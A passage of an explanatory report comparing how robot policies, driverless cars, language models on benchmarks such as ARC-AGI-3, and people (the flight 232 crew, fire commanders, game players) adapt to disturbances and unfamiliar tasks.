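These average losses understate how often a change causes a failure, because a change occasionally turns a failure into a success. MolmoAct2 solved 6,427 of the undisturbed cases. After the change, it failed 1,336 of these, or 20.8 percent, but solved 264 that it had failed before. SmolVLA had the smallest loss in percentage points, but only because it solved so few undisturbed cases. It failed 56.1 percent of those after the change, the largest share of any policy.

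Moving the target was the most harmful change for eleven of the fourteen policies. Changes in lighting and appearance usually did much less harm, but policies had different weaknesses. Fast-WAM, a world-action model, for example, went from 43.4 percent success to 0.3 percent when noise appeared in the picture. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for world-action models, which predict how a scene will develop. The three best policies after a change were VLA models, and the next two were world-action models. The policies also differed in size and training, so the test can't isolate the effect of their design.

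Part of the trouble might come from movements that a policy chose before the change. Most of these policies plan several movements at once and carry them out before using another camera picture. In the six policies for which Zhang and colleagues recorded this, the arm made between 2 and 7.5 outdated movements on average after a change. Using new pictures more often did not close the gap. Across 18 settings in four policies, with a new picture after every 2 to 16 movements, success after a change stayed 11.1 to 23.0 points below success without one. X-VLA even did worse with more frequent pictures, succeeding after a change in 39.2 percent of cases with a new picture every 16 movements but in only 10.8 percent with one every 2. The shorter interval also meant a shorter plan, so the drop may not come from the frequency alone.

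Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the difficulty came from the change itself or from the new conditions. They repeated all 1,000 camera cases for three policies, with the camera in its new position from the start. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Policy | Original view throughout | New view from the start | New view from mid-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2 | 1.3 | 12.4 |
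| π0.5 | 79.5 | 51.3 | 55.3 |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5 | 68.8 | 72.6 |

All three policies did better when the camera moved midway than when the view was unfamiliar from the start, presumably because the arm had already covered some of the distance under the familiar view. Most of the loss for X-VLA and π0.5 therefore came from the unfamiliar view rather than from the sudden change. Timing did matter in 84 cases, where a policy succeeded with either view throughout but failed when the view changed midway. In 13 of those cases, the policy made no outdated movements.

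### Changes to the robot, and several changes at once

A robot's hardware or setup can change while the scene stays the same, as when someone bumps a camera, the grippers wear down, or a technician bolts the arm to a different table. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied eleven features of a simulated robot's hardware and setup, each at five levels of severity, and kept the tasks the same. The eight models tested under every condition averaged 93.2 percent success on the standard robot, and 91.4, 84.5, 76.7, 59.1 and 50.9 percent as severity increased. The effects varied widely by feature. At the middle level, moving the main camera cut success to 44.8 percent, while errors in the hand position reported to the model had no measurable effect.

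The models apparently judged the hand's position from the camera image and made little use of the reported position. To check this, Cui and colleagues fed similar errors to the software that drives the arm's joints, so that the arm moved wrongly. Errors of 2 centimetres cut one model's success rate from 96 to 47 percent.

Training on varied pictures helped only with some faults. Cui and colleagues compared two versions of the same model, one of which had extra training on LIBERO-Plus. The extra training raised the success rate with a moved camera from 59.0 to 78.7 percent. But when the arm's coordinate axes were slightly rotated relative to the camera's, a fault that does not alter the picture, the two versions scored 67.3 and 66.3 percent. Another model, X-VLA, scored 96.8 percent with that fault, nearly as much as without it. X-VLA outputs the position the hand should reach, while many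 other models output how far the hand should move from where it is. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed goal lets the arm keep correcting the remaining error, whereas errors in relative movements can add up. X-VLA scored only 29.5 percent with a moved camera, so this design does not protect against every fault.

Both tests introduced one change at a time. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, combined six changes: the camera, the lighting, the arm's starting position, picture quality, errors in movement and the wording of the instruction. They ran six policies on 400 simulated cases at three levels of severity, first with each disturbance alone and then with all six together at the same strengths.

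At the middle level, the share of cases that one model, OpenVLA-OFT, solved under all six disturbances combined was within 0.25 percentage points of the share in which it passed all six separate tests, but the two sets of cases differed. In 54 cases it passed every separate test and failed the combined one, and in 55 others it failed at least one separate test but passed the combined one. For another model, VLA-JEPA, such reversals affected up to 34.5 percent of cases.

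At the mildest level, VLA-JEPA failed 52 of the 400 combined tests, and in 39 of those cases it had passed all six separate tests. This is partly because it passed all six in most cases, 352 of the 400. It failed the combined test in 11 percent of those 352 cases and in 27 percent of the other 48. The separate tests therefore helped predict failures, but an engineer who relied on them would have missed three-quarters of the failures. Chance may also explain some of the 39 cases, because VLA-JEPA's choices involve some randomness. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests and got similar totals, but this does not prove that the same cases failed again.

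### What one new demonstration can do

The low scores may understate what these models can do. In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a model facing a new camera view retains the ability to grasp and move. They attribute the failures to the part that processes images, which misrepresents where things are to the rest of the model, and argue that a small correction to that part should restore most of the lost performance.

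They tested this on π0.5, which succeeded in 48.5 percent of simulated LIBERO attempts from unfamiliar viewpoints. For each task, they recorded one demonstration from the new viewpoint and used it for brief extra training. The smallest correction multiplies each of the 2,048 numbers in the model's description of an image patch by a learned value and adds another. It has about 4,000 adjustable values, in a model with billions, and raised success to 87.1 percent. A larger correction, with 4.7 million values in the part of the model that processes images, raised it to 90.8 percent. Conventional extra training, which adjusted 467 million values throughout the model, did no better, at 90.3 percent.

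This is good evidence that the model still has the necessary movements when the viewpoint is unfamiliar, because changing a few thousand values in its description of the picture could hardly have supplied them. Even without correction, π0.5 succeeded in 93.5 to 96.2 percent of attempts when only the lighting, the background or the picture noise changed, so its weakness was specific to the camera's position.

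The result is compatible with the failures in LIBERO-MAX, where Zhang and colleagues gave the same model no extra training and it scored 51.3 percent when it started with a moved camera. The adaptation measured by Li, Zhang and colleagues requires someone to notice that the camera has moved, perform each task once from the new view and run the extra training. That might take an afternoon in a factory, but it is no use to an arm whose camera shifts halfway through a reach. Correcting the picture-processing part is also unlikely to help with faults that leave the picture unchanged, like the rotated sense of direction in the tests by Cui and colleagues.

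Nearly all these figures come from simulation. Li, Zhang and colleagues also adapted a real arm to a new viewpoint, using one demonstration for each of five tasks, including stacking blocks and closing a microwave door. They report consistent success but give no success rate for each task. In another trial, a person moved a block while the arm was reaching for it, and the arm followed and grasped it. This kind of change did the most harm in LIBERO-MAX. The trial shows that real arms can sometimes cope with it, but not how often.

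Physical tests are scarce because each one takes time and someone has to reset the scene. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* that researchers usually run fewer than 15 per task. Even 15 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 18 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Liao and colleagues ran 2,331 physical trials of three tasks while varying the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint. They used the results to develop a method for picking the most informative trial to run next. It typically saved 20 to 40 trials out of 100. They also report that earlier studies found robot policies more sensitive to the camera and starting positions than to lighting and background, the same order as in LIBERO-MAX.

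A fixed list of tasks can hide failures too. In *RoboPlayground*, Wang, Ung and colleagues (2026) let people describe new block-building tasks in ordinary language and turned the descriptions into simulated tests. Policies failed on variations in wording and in what counted as success, which the standard tests had not revealed.

### Two cases on the road

Driverless cars have operated in the real world far more than robot arms have, and there are public records of their accidents. Their software combines learned parts with rules that engineers wrote, so a learned model may not have been at fault when a car fails on the road.

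In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said in its order suspending the company's permits that the car then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it. It travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 miles per hour. Cruise recalled 950 cars the next month and said in its recall notice that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling out of the traffic lane was a routine meant to make the car safer after a crash, and it is reasonable after an ordinary side impact. Because the software misclassified this collision, the routine made the woman's injuries worse.

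The second case involved many cars and little physical danger. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and a number of driverless taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, stopped in the street and added to the congestion. Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. According to the company, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a sudden rise in requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting. Waymo suspended the service that evening. It later announced an update that gives cars information about power cuts so that they can cross more decisively. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the service, said it was looking into the events.

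These cars had encountered dark traffic lights before and had a rule for them, but it was unusual for so many cars to reach one at the same time. All the cars share the same staff, who can fall behind when many need help at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff can answer 1,200 requests an hour, which is plenty on a normal day. If 1,500 an hour arrive during a power cut, 300 cars are waiting after the first hour, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes.

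Waymo's overall safety record is much better than these scenes might suggest. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries than they would expect from human drivers on comparable roads. The researchers work for Waymo, but they published in a peer-reviewed journal, and the difference is too large to dismiss as chance. The figure is an average over the conditions the cars usually drive in, so a citywide power cut barely affects it. Crash statistics also leave out cars that block a junction without hitting anything, even if they delay an ambulance.

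## Language models on altered and entirely new tasks

Researchers can make a task unfamiliar to a language model by changing a detail in a well-known problem so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. The altered problem still contains everything needed to solve it, and the main danger is that the model answers the version in its training data. Researchers can also set a new task without instructions, where the model has no remembered answer and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out.

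### Familiar problems with a changed detail

Stadelmann's reworded surgeon riddle, which states that the surgeon is the boy's father, is one such problem. The rewording made the riddle easier, since a reader new to it could repeat what the text said, but the model probably used the familiar phrasing as a shortcut to the old answer, "mother". One answer from one model can't show how often this happens.

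*GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 study, measured the effect on a larger scale. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned school mathematics problems from a popular test into templates, then varied the names and numbers. Models' scores varied between versions of the same problem and fell when the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant remark reduced accuracy much more, by up to 65 percent. In a problem about how many kiwis a boy had picked, some models subtracted five that were described as smaller than average.

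Those models are now old. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026, has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, so school arithmetic is unlikely to trouble it. But it may still be misled by irrelevant remarks. To find out, researchers would need to give current models both versions of each problem and compare the scores. They would also need fresh alterations, because published ones may enter later training data along with their answers. Some newer tests change the rules instead of the numbers. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) mentions one called NewtonBench, which alters well-known laws of physics so that a model can't succeed by recalling the textbook version.

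### New rules from a few examples

In 2019 François Chollet released ARC-AGI-1, which tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. For example, a rule might be to fill every closed shape with the colour of its outline. Every task has a different rule, but the rules rely only on basic ideas such as objects and geometry. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, people need about 30 seconds for an average task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private test tasks scored 97 and 98 percent.

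For years, making language models larger barely raised their scores. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation. The best models of autumn 2026 score 98.5 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

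The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its tasks combine several steps and take people about five minutes each. The winner of that year's competition solved 24 percent of the tasks with a small model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 95.8 percent in November 2026.

The old failure on these puzzles has therefore disappeared, but the reason is disputed. Models receive the grids as numbers. When the foundation checked Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC tasks use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any link between numbers and colours. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the training data contained many ARC tasks.

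Keeping the test tasks secret only partly protects a test. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar tasks, check the solutions with a program, and train on the reasoning that worked. After training on millions of such tasks, the secret ones may be familiar to the model. The foundation believes that something like this happened with both tests, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Games without instructions

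ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each game uses some or all of the available controls, which are five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. The player gets no instructions and must work out what the shapes are, what the keys do and how to win. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

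*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes one of the public games. Clicking a tile changes its colour, and the player has to discover that small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours should match a reference colour and which should differ. Later levels add controls that change several tiles at once.

The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make the games unlike existing video games. They also tested whether one program could solve two of their games and still be at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined, to check that the games differed enough. They published 25 games and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the public ones should help less.

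To set a human standard, the foundation paid members of the public $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session at a test centre in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100 percent of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's game logs that the average tester scored 48 percent.

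The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model's credit for the level is

(human actions / model's actions)²

so a model that needs twice as many actions as people earns a quarter of the credit. At five times the human count, when the credit has fallen to 4 percent, the foundation stops the run. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action. Later levels carry more weight: in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model can earn slightly more than full credit on a level by beating the human count, but its score for a game can't exceed 100 percent.

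This formula makes low scores hard to interpret. A model that finished every level of every game at three times the human count would score only 11 percent. One that finished only the opening levels, at twice the human count, would score 1/15 × 1/4, or 1.7 percent. The best model at the March release scored 0.50 percent. If it had earned all of that by finishing opening levels at the human count, it would have finished one in about every thirteen games.

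The table shows the record since then, in percent, on one of the private sets of 55 games. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | Standard |
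| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9 | Provider Adapter |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46 | Not stated |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72 | Not stated |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09 | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00 | Not stated |

ARC Prize lists GPT-6's 99.95 percent in the same column as the later scores, so the later scores probably also come from the more generous harness and shouldn't be compared with the 62.7. Only a few models score high. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Inferring a rule from examples evidently isn't enough for a game in which the player has to produce them.

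### What the harness contributes

A language model has no information from earlier requests unless the software around it sends that information back. This software, the *harness*, stores the history, passes on each new grid and carries out the model's chosen action. In the Standard harness, the model receives any notes it wrote in earlier replies, but not the private reasoning behind them.

OpenAI examined the effect after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. Sol had to work out the game again after every action, and the harness dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI then turned on two settings that it also uses in its own products. One kept the private reasoning, and the other, *compaction*, replaced a long history with a summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text.

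OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure. But The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts settings that weren't developed for this test and that every customer can use. He thinks comparisons may be unfair when each company's model runs under different settings, but considers this tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize's *Provider Adapter* harness keeps the reasoning and compacts long histories in a similar way. With it, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. More thinking can't account for the gain, because even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

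The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person.) The harness contains no information about the games. With the same kind of memory, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3 percent on the easier public set, so most of the increase from there to 99.9 percent must come from the newer model. The Next Web is right, however, that 99.9 percent should not be compared with Sol's 7.8 percent, because the two results come from different tests. The comparable figures are 7.8 and 62.7 percent.

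Which of Astra's scores better reflects its adaptability depends on what one wants to know. The people in San Francisco could remember what they had thought a minute earlier, so the score with the adapter gives the closer comparison with them. The Standard harness also tests whether a model can judge what it will need later and write it down. Astra did this partly by inventing a shorthand. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recorded the turn, the player's position, what the player was carrying and which way it faced. A model that will work for weeks needs this skill too, because it will have more history than any harness can send back.

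A harness can also contain the engineers' own solution. Before the release, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on public games those researchers hadn't seen. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without a harness and 97.1 percent with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0 percent with or without the harness. The foundation therefore keeps such harnesses off its official leaderboard. If an engineer has to study each failure and rewrite the software, the engineer does much of the adapting.

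Lehmann and Vahdati tested whether models could do this engineering themselves. In each of 27 runs, a model wrote its own harness, received the results from five games and revised the harness twice. The revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on those five games, but by only 2.8 points on twenty others. The 95 percent interval for the second figure runs from −1.4 to 7.4, so the true average benefit could be zero. Models sometimes built harnesses that scored close to the maximum, but they were much less reliable at distinguishing improvements that would carry over to other games from those that suited only the five they had seen results from.

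Even a perfect score is earned under simplified conditions. ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic (the same action in the same state always has the same result), that their mechanics and goals are fixed, and that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. It does not claim that Astra is AGI. A player can also restart a level, no opponent changes the rules, and the games are short enough for a harness to retain the whole experience.

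Reports about GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that a model can score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and still work unreliably. According to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), which relies on another outlet, users complained that the model interrupted long tasks with strange questions and repeated steps in loops. The model also scored 53 on an index of programming ability, the same as its predecessor. The programming score is a measurement, but the complaints are weak evidence because nobody knows how many users had no trouble.

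### How much of the difficulty was visual

People saw the games as coloured pictures, while language models received each grid of more than 4,000 cells as text. Some of the models' early failures may therefore have come from not recognising the shapes. Battleday and colleagues tested this by rewriting five of the public games so that each position fitted into a short string of characters.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40 percent on the official test in March, completed every level of all five. It took an average of 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people. The medians were nearly equal, at 24 for the model and 23 for people, so a few long human attempts probably explain the difference between the averages.

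Vision can't explain all of the large difference from 0.40 percent. Some of the original puzzles are spatial by nature, so the new versions were not exact copies and may have been easier in other ways. The five originals also came from the easier public set. Battleday and colleagues kept Gemini's reasoning from one move to the next, which the official harness did not, so memory changed along with vision. They also pooled runs from two harnesses and used the best run on each game.

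The foundation argues that perception is not the limiting factor, because the Duke harness enabled Opus 4.6 to solve a game from the same grids. But that harness let the model write code to search and transform its record of earlier grids, which could have helped it pick out objects. GPT-5.6 Sol provides clearer evidence, because its score nearly tripled when OpenAI changed only how the harness handled memory. At least for that model, then, a large part of the difficulty wasn't visual. Isolating the visual part would require running one model on matched text and grid versions of the same games with the same memory.

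Discovery is still hard without pictures. DiG-bench itself consists of 70 other games, all in short strings of text, with hidden rules and goals. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, the player faces a barrier three cells wide, has a bridge that is too short, and must discover that standing on a certain symbol triples the bridge's length. Many games include a sandbox where players can experiment without using up the level's steps.

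Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games. When Battleday and colleagues gave it a short description of each game's rules and goal, but no advice on strategy, it won 69. Evidently it could read the positions and plan its moves, but mostly didn't know the rules. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, won 50 games without any description. At least one person won each game on a first attempt, but the players included academics and members of puzzle-solving communities, and some attempts lasted more than an hour. The human result proves that the games are solvable, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary people would win.

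More elaborate harnesses did not help on the 20 hardest games. Prime Agent, a system built around Opus 5, had scored 95.5 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but on these 20 it did no better than Opus 5 in a basic harness. The basic harness already preserved the model's reasoning, which may be why a more elaborate one added little. Battleday and colleagues finished their tests in August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out.

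### Scale, or training for the test

Some people see this record as evidence that models become able to handle novelty as they get larger. Others think developers eventually train for every benchmark, so its tasks stop being novel.

The history of ARC-AGI-1 suggests that making models larger is not enough. Language models grew enormously between 2020 and 2024, but their scores rose by only five percentage points. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, even the newest models of March 2026 did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without working through intermediate steps. Scores rose when models began to reason at length before answering. The claim about scale fits these results much better if "scale" includes the computation used for such reasoning and for training models to do it.

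Training for the test also explains part of the models' scores. OpenAI trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and the colours in Gemini's reasoning suggest that it had similar training. The evidence for ARC-AGI-3 is more indirect. Its private games are unlike the public ones, so memorising the public games wouldn't produce a score near 100 percent. But a company could train a model on thousands of invented games of the same general type, and outsiders can't inspect the training data to check. Battleday and colleagues suspect that developers now train on so many interactive environments that many short games can be "interpolated from training data". Like Chollet's claim about manifolds, this is hard to test unless someone defines in advance which games lie between the training examples.

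The two explanations are also compatible. Practice on thousands of games could teach a model a general method of trying each control, noting what changes, guessing the goal and then planning. A model that used this method to solve a private game would be adapting, but the method could still be useless in tasks with no levels and no clear sign of success. OpenAI offers a small piece of evidence for transfer between games. GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which was released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and text about the original would have been available for training.

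The most informative score on a new test is the first one, before developers can prepare for it. On ARC-AGI-3 that score was below 1 percent, though a better harness would probably have raised it. On DiG-bench, Opus 5 won 50 of 70 games that had never appeared on the internet, which is hard to explain by memorised answers. By then, however, developers had known for months that games with hidden rules were an important test. Clearer evidence of how models handle new tasks would come from a different kind of task, scored on the day of its release, with enough memory for the model to learn as it goes.

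## How people improvise and when they fail

To improvise, people have to notice that their plan no longer fits, work out what is happening, put together a new course of action from means they know, try it, and correct it as results come in. These steps can overlap, and people often repeat some of them. David Mendonça and William Wallace's 2007 model of improvisation in emergencies concentrates on two decisions. Responders have to judge whether any planned procedure suits the emergency and can still be carried out. If not, they have to rework what they know into a new procedure while there is still time to use it. Searching longer may turn up a better idea, but it leaves less time to act.

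### Steering an airliner with its engines

On 19 July 1989, United Airlines flight 232 was cruising at 37,000 feet with 296 people on board when the tail engine of the three-engined DC-10 broke apart. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), flying fragments cut the lines of two hydraulic systems, and the break-up tore away parts of the third, which drew its power from the same engine. A DC-10's pilots need hydraulic pressure to move the control surfaces on its wings and tail, so their controls stopped working. The manufacturer, the airline and the regulator had all thought the loss of all three systems too unlikely to need a procedure. Crews practised losing two systems, but not all three.

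Almost at once, the flight engineer saw the hydraulic gauges at zero, and the first officer said he could not control the aircraft as it entered a descending right turn. The captain tried the controls and got no response. He then reduced the left engine's thrust, and the wings began to level. Uneven thrust swings an aircraft's nose to one side, and the shape of a DC-10's wings turns that swing into a roll.

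The crew also tried a backup pump, which did not restore pressure, and radioed the airline's maintenance experts, who had no further instructions. Thirteen minutes after the failure, a DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger came to the cockpit to help. The captain sent him back to inspect the wings through the cabin windows, then put him in charge of the throttles. He used one hand for each throttle because the two remaining engines needed different settings.

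The hardest thing to control was a slow rise and fall called a *phugoid*. With its tail surfaces stuck, an aircraft tends towards the speed at which its lift balances its weight. If it flies more slowly than that, it sinks and gains speed, then overshoots that speed, climbs and slows down again. In a large jet the cycle takes about a minute. Small, well-timed changes in thrust can damp it, but on flight 232 a manoeuvre could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect, so the crew had to correct for where the aircraft was going to be.

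They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the engine failed. The aircraft was flying at about 215 knots and sinking at 1,620 feet a minute. The captain reported that the nose and the right wing dropped about 100 feet above the ground. At that rate of descent, fewer than four seconds remained, so no change in thrust could have corrected the drop in time. The aircraft broke up and burned. The crash killed 112 people, including one who died a month later, and 184 survived.

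The NTSB later asked experienced DC-10 pilots to fly the same emergency in a simulator that reproduced the damaged aircraft's behaviour. They could control the speed, direction, touchdown point or rate of descent separately, but controlling all four at once was virtually impossible. The NTSB concluded that training would not have helped and that a successful landing on a runway was impossible. It judged that the crew had "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

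The crew's improvisation restored enough control to reach an airport, but not enough to land safely. The NTSB also describes a 1985 case in which the crew of a Boeing 747 in Japan lost all four hydraulic systems and tried to steer with the engines. The aircraft crashed, killing more than 500 people. The two aircraft had different damage, so the outcomes do not show which crew improvised better.

### Recognising a situation

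The cockpit recording from flight 232 begins ten minutes after the engine failure, so it does not show how the captain came to use the engines for steering. The best-known general account of how people make quick decisions comes from the psychologist Gary Klein. In the 1980s he and his colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents involving 156 decisions. For about four out of five decisions, the commanders did not describe comparing options. They recognised a familiar type of situation and used that to decide what to do. Klein called this *recognition-primed decision making*.

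When a case was less straightforward, a commander would imagine carrying out the action at the fire at hand. If the imagined action went wrong, the commander changed it or moved on to another. For instance, a commander might think of sending a crew up a staircase, picture smoke cutting off their way back, and decide to use ladders outside instead.

These findings rest on people's memories of their own thinking, which may omit options they considered only briefly. They also come from experts working in their own field. An unfamiliar fire may resemble no type the commander knows, or may resemble the wrong one. Imagining the result of an action is especially useful in these cases, because the commander can reject a familiar action before it puts anyone in danger.

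### Finding a solution in a few attempts

*Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum, 2019) uses a computer game to study imagined trials. Each level is a flat scene of ramps, containers and loose objects, and the player has to get a red object into a green area. The player places one of three unfamiliar tools in the scene, then watches it fall and push other objects. In one level the tool has to set off a catapult, and in another it has to prop up a seesaw so a ball can roll across. After a miss, the player can reset the scene and try again.

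The researchers recruited 94 people online and gave each of them 14 of the 20 levels. On average, people solved 81 percent of the levels and made 4.5 attempts per level. Everyone who tried the easiest level solved it, while 69 percent of those who tried the hardest failed.

Allen and colleagues then wrote a program that works in three steps.

1. It picks a movable object and considers placing a tool above or below it.
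2. It simulates the result four times, with random errors in how things collide, and measures how much closer the red object comes to the green area than it would with no tool.
3. It shifts its later proposals towards those that worked well, whether in simulation or in the game.

If a proposal looks good enough, the program tries it in the game. If several proposals in a row fall short, it tries the best of them. The program averaged 4.2 attempts per level, close to the human figure, and mostly the same levels were hard for both. Removing any of the three steps made its results less like people's, but in a second experiment, with ten new levels and 50 new people, removing the third step made no reliable difference.

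A neural network that had practised on 4,500 similar levels did barely better than a program that placed tools at random. It had learned which placements tended to succeed but could not simulate a new one. This is limited evidence against learning, because the network's design dates from 2015 and the researchers gave the successful program the game's own physics. The experiment shows that someone who can roughly predict how objects will behave needs only a few real attempts, but it doesn't explain how people acquire that ability.

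### What players already know

People can improvise partly because they know a great deal before they start. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps in a simple game where a figure has to climb ladders, avoid enemies and spikes, fetch a key and reach a door. Players got no instructions beyond the arrow keys. The researchers made versions of the game that hid different clues, and 120 people played each version.

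| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 |
| The background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Pictures mislead (enemies look like coins, for example) | 6.1 |
| The background misleads, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects, with decoy blocks all around | 7.7 |
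| All the visual clues above are hidden | 20 |

The pictures helped players guess the goal. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. In the hardest version, players moved almost at random and died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original. Many gave up, even after the researchers more than doubled the pay, so the 20-minute figure probably understates the difficulty.

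The researchers also compared people with a program that learned by trial and error, with an added incentive to explore. On a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 actions and the program about 4 million, or roughly 1,300 times as many. When the pictures were unfamiliar, people needed about 6,500 actions and the program's figure hardly changed, so the ratio fell to about 600. Recognizing the pictures explains only part of people's advantage, since players still knew how things fall, how arrow keys work and that games have goals.

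The program also had some built-in assumptions. It needed nearly twice as many actions when platforms no longer looked like other platforms and ladders no longer looked like other ladders. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the type of neural network it used, which implicitly treats similar-looking things alike.

### Thinking aloud in unfamiliar games

Language models also start with a lot of knowledge, and the best now get nearly full marks on ARC-AGI-3's games, which come without instructions. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) compared how people and language-model agents learn 25 of these games in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*. They asked people to think aloud as they played, and kept 144 completed games from 64 players. They compared these with public records of agents, including 119 completed games by agents in three kinds of custom harness.

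The researchers listed the rules of each game and added code that recorded when each rule first took effect. GPT-5.6 Sol then used the records to identify when a player or agent first understood each rule, and what each series of actions was for. The researchers checked 100 of its judgements about understanding, and 97 were right. In the table, "agents" means language models in harnesses.

| Measure | People | Agents |
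|---|---|---|
| Average actions between a rule's first effect and its recognition | 90.8 | 24.4 |
| Completed games with an analogy to something outside the game | 25.7% | 21.8% |
| Completed games with a rough description of a rule | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Information-seeking actions that test a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Information-seeking actions with no hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Wrong beliefs about rules that were later corrected | 11 of 15 | 451 of 593 |
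| Failed plans followed by recovery | 916 of 1,002 | 728 of 822 |

People and agents both used analogies. One person thought an object was a teleport pipe from a Mario game, then dropped the idea when it did not behave like one. People worked with rough rules more often than agents did. One human player thought an enemy was following their path and planned to lure it on a detour, without knowing how far behind it would stay. In the same game, an agent recorded a patrolling enemy's route as five exact row numbers and calculated that a round trip took eight moves.

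People took more actions than agents to grasp the rules, and even after grasping all the main ones, they needed another 95.1 actions on average to finish a level, compared with 49.2 for agents. But the researchers told players that speaking in detail mattered more than speed, and a player may understand a rule some time before mentioning it. The count also leaves out agents' reasoning between actions. The difference in exploring without a hypothesis is also uncertain, because 35.5 percent of agents' information-seeking actions fell into more than one category, compared with 0.1 percent of people's.

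The high recovery rates cover only completed games, so they omit players who gave up because they never found their mistake. Even so, these games don't support the idea that only people test guesses, draw analogies and correct themselves.

### The fire at Mann Gulch

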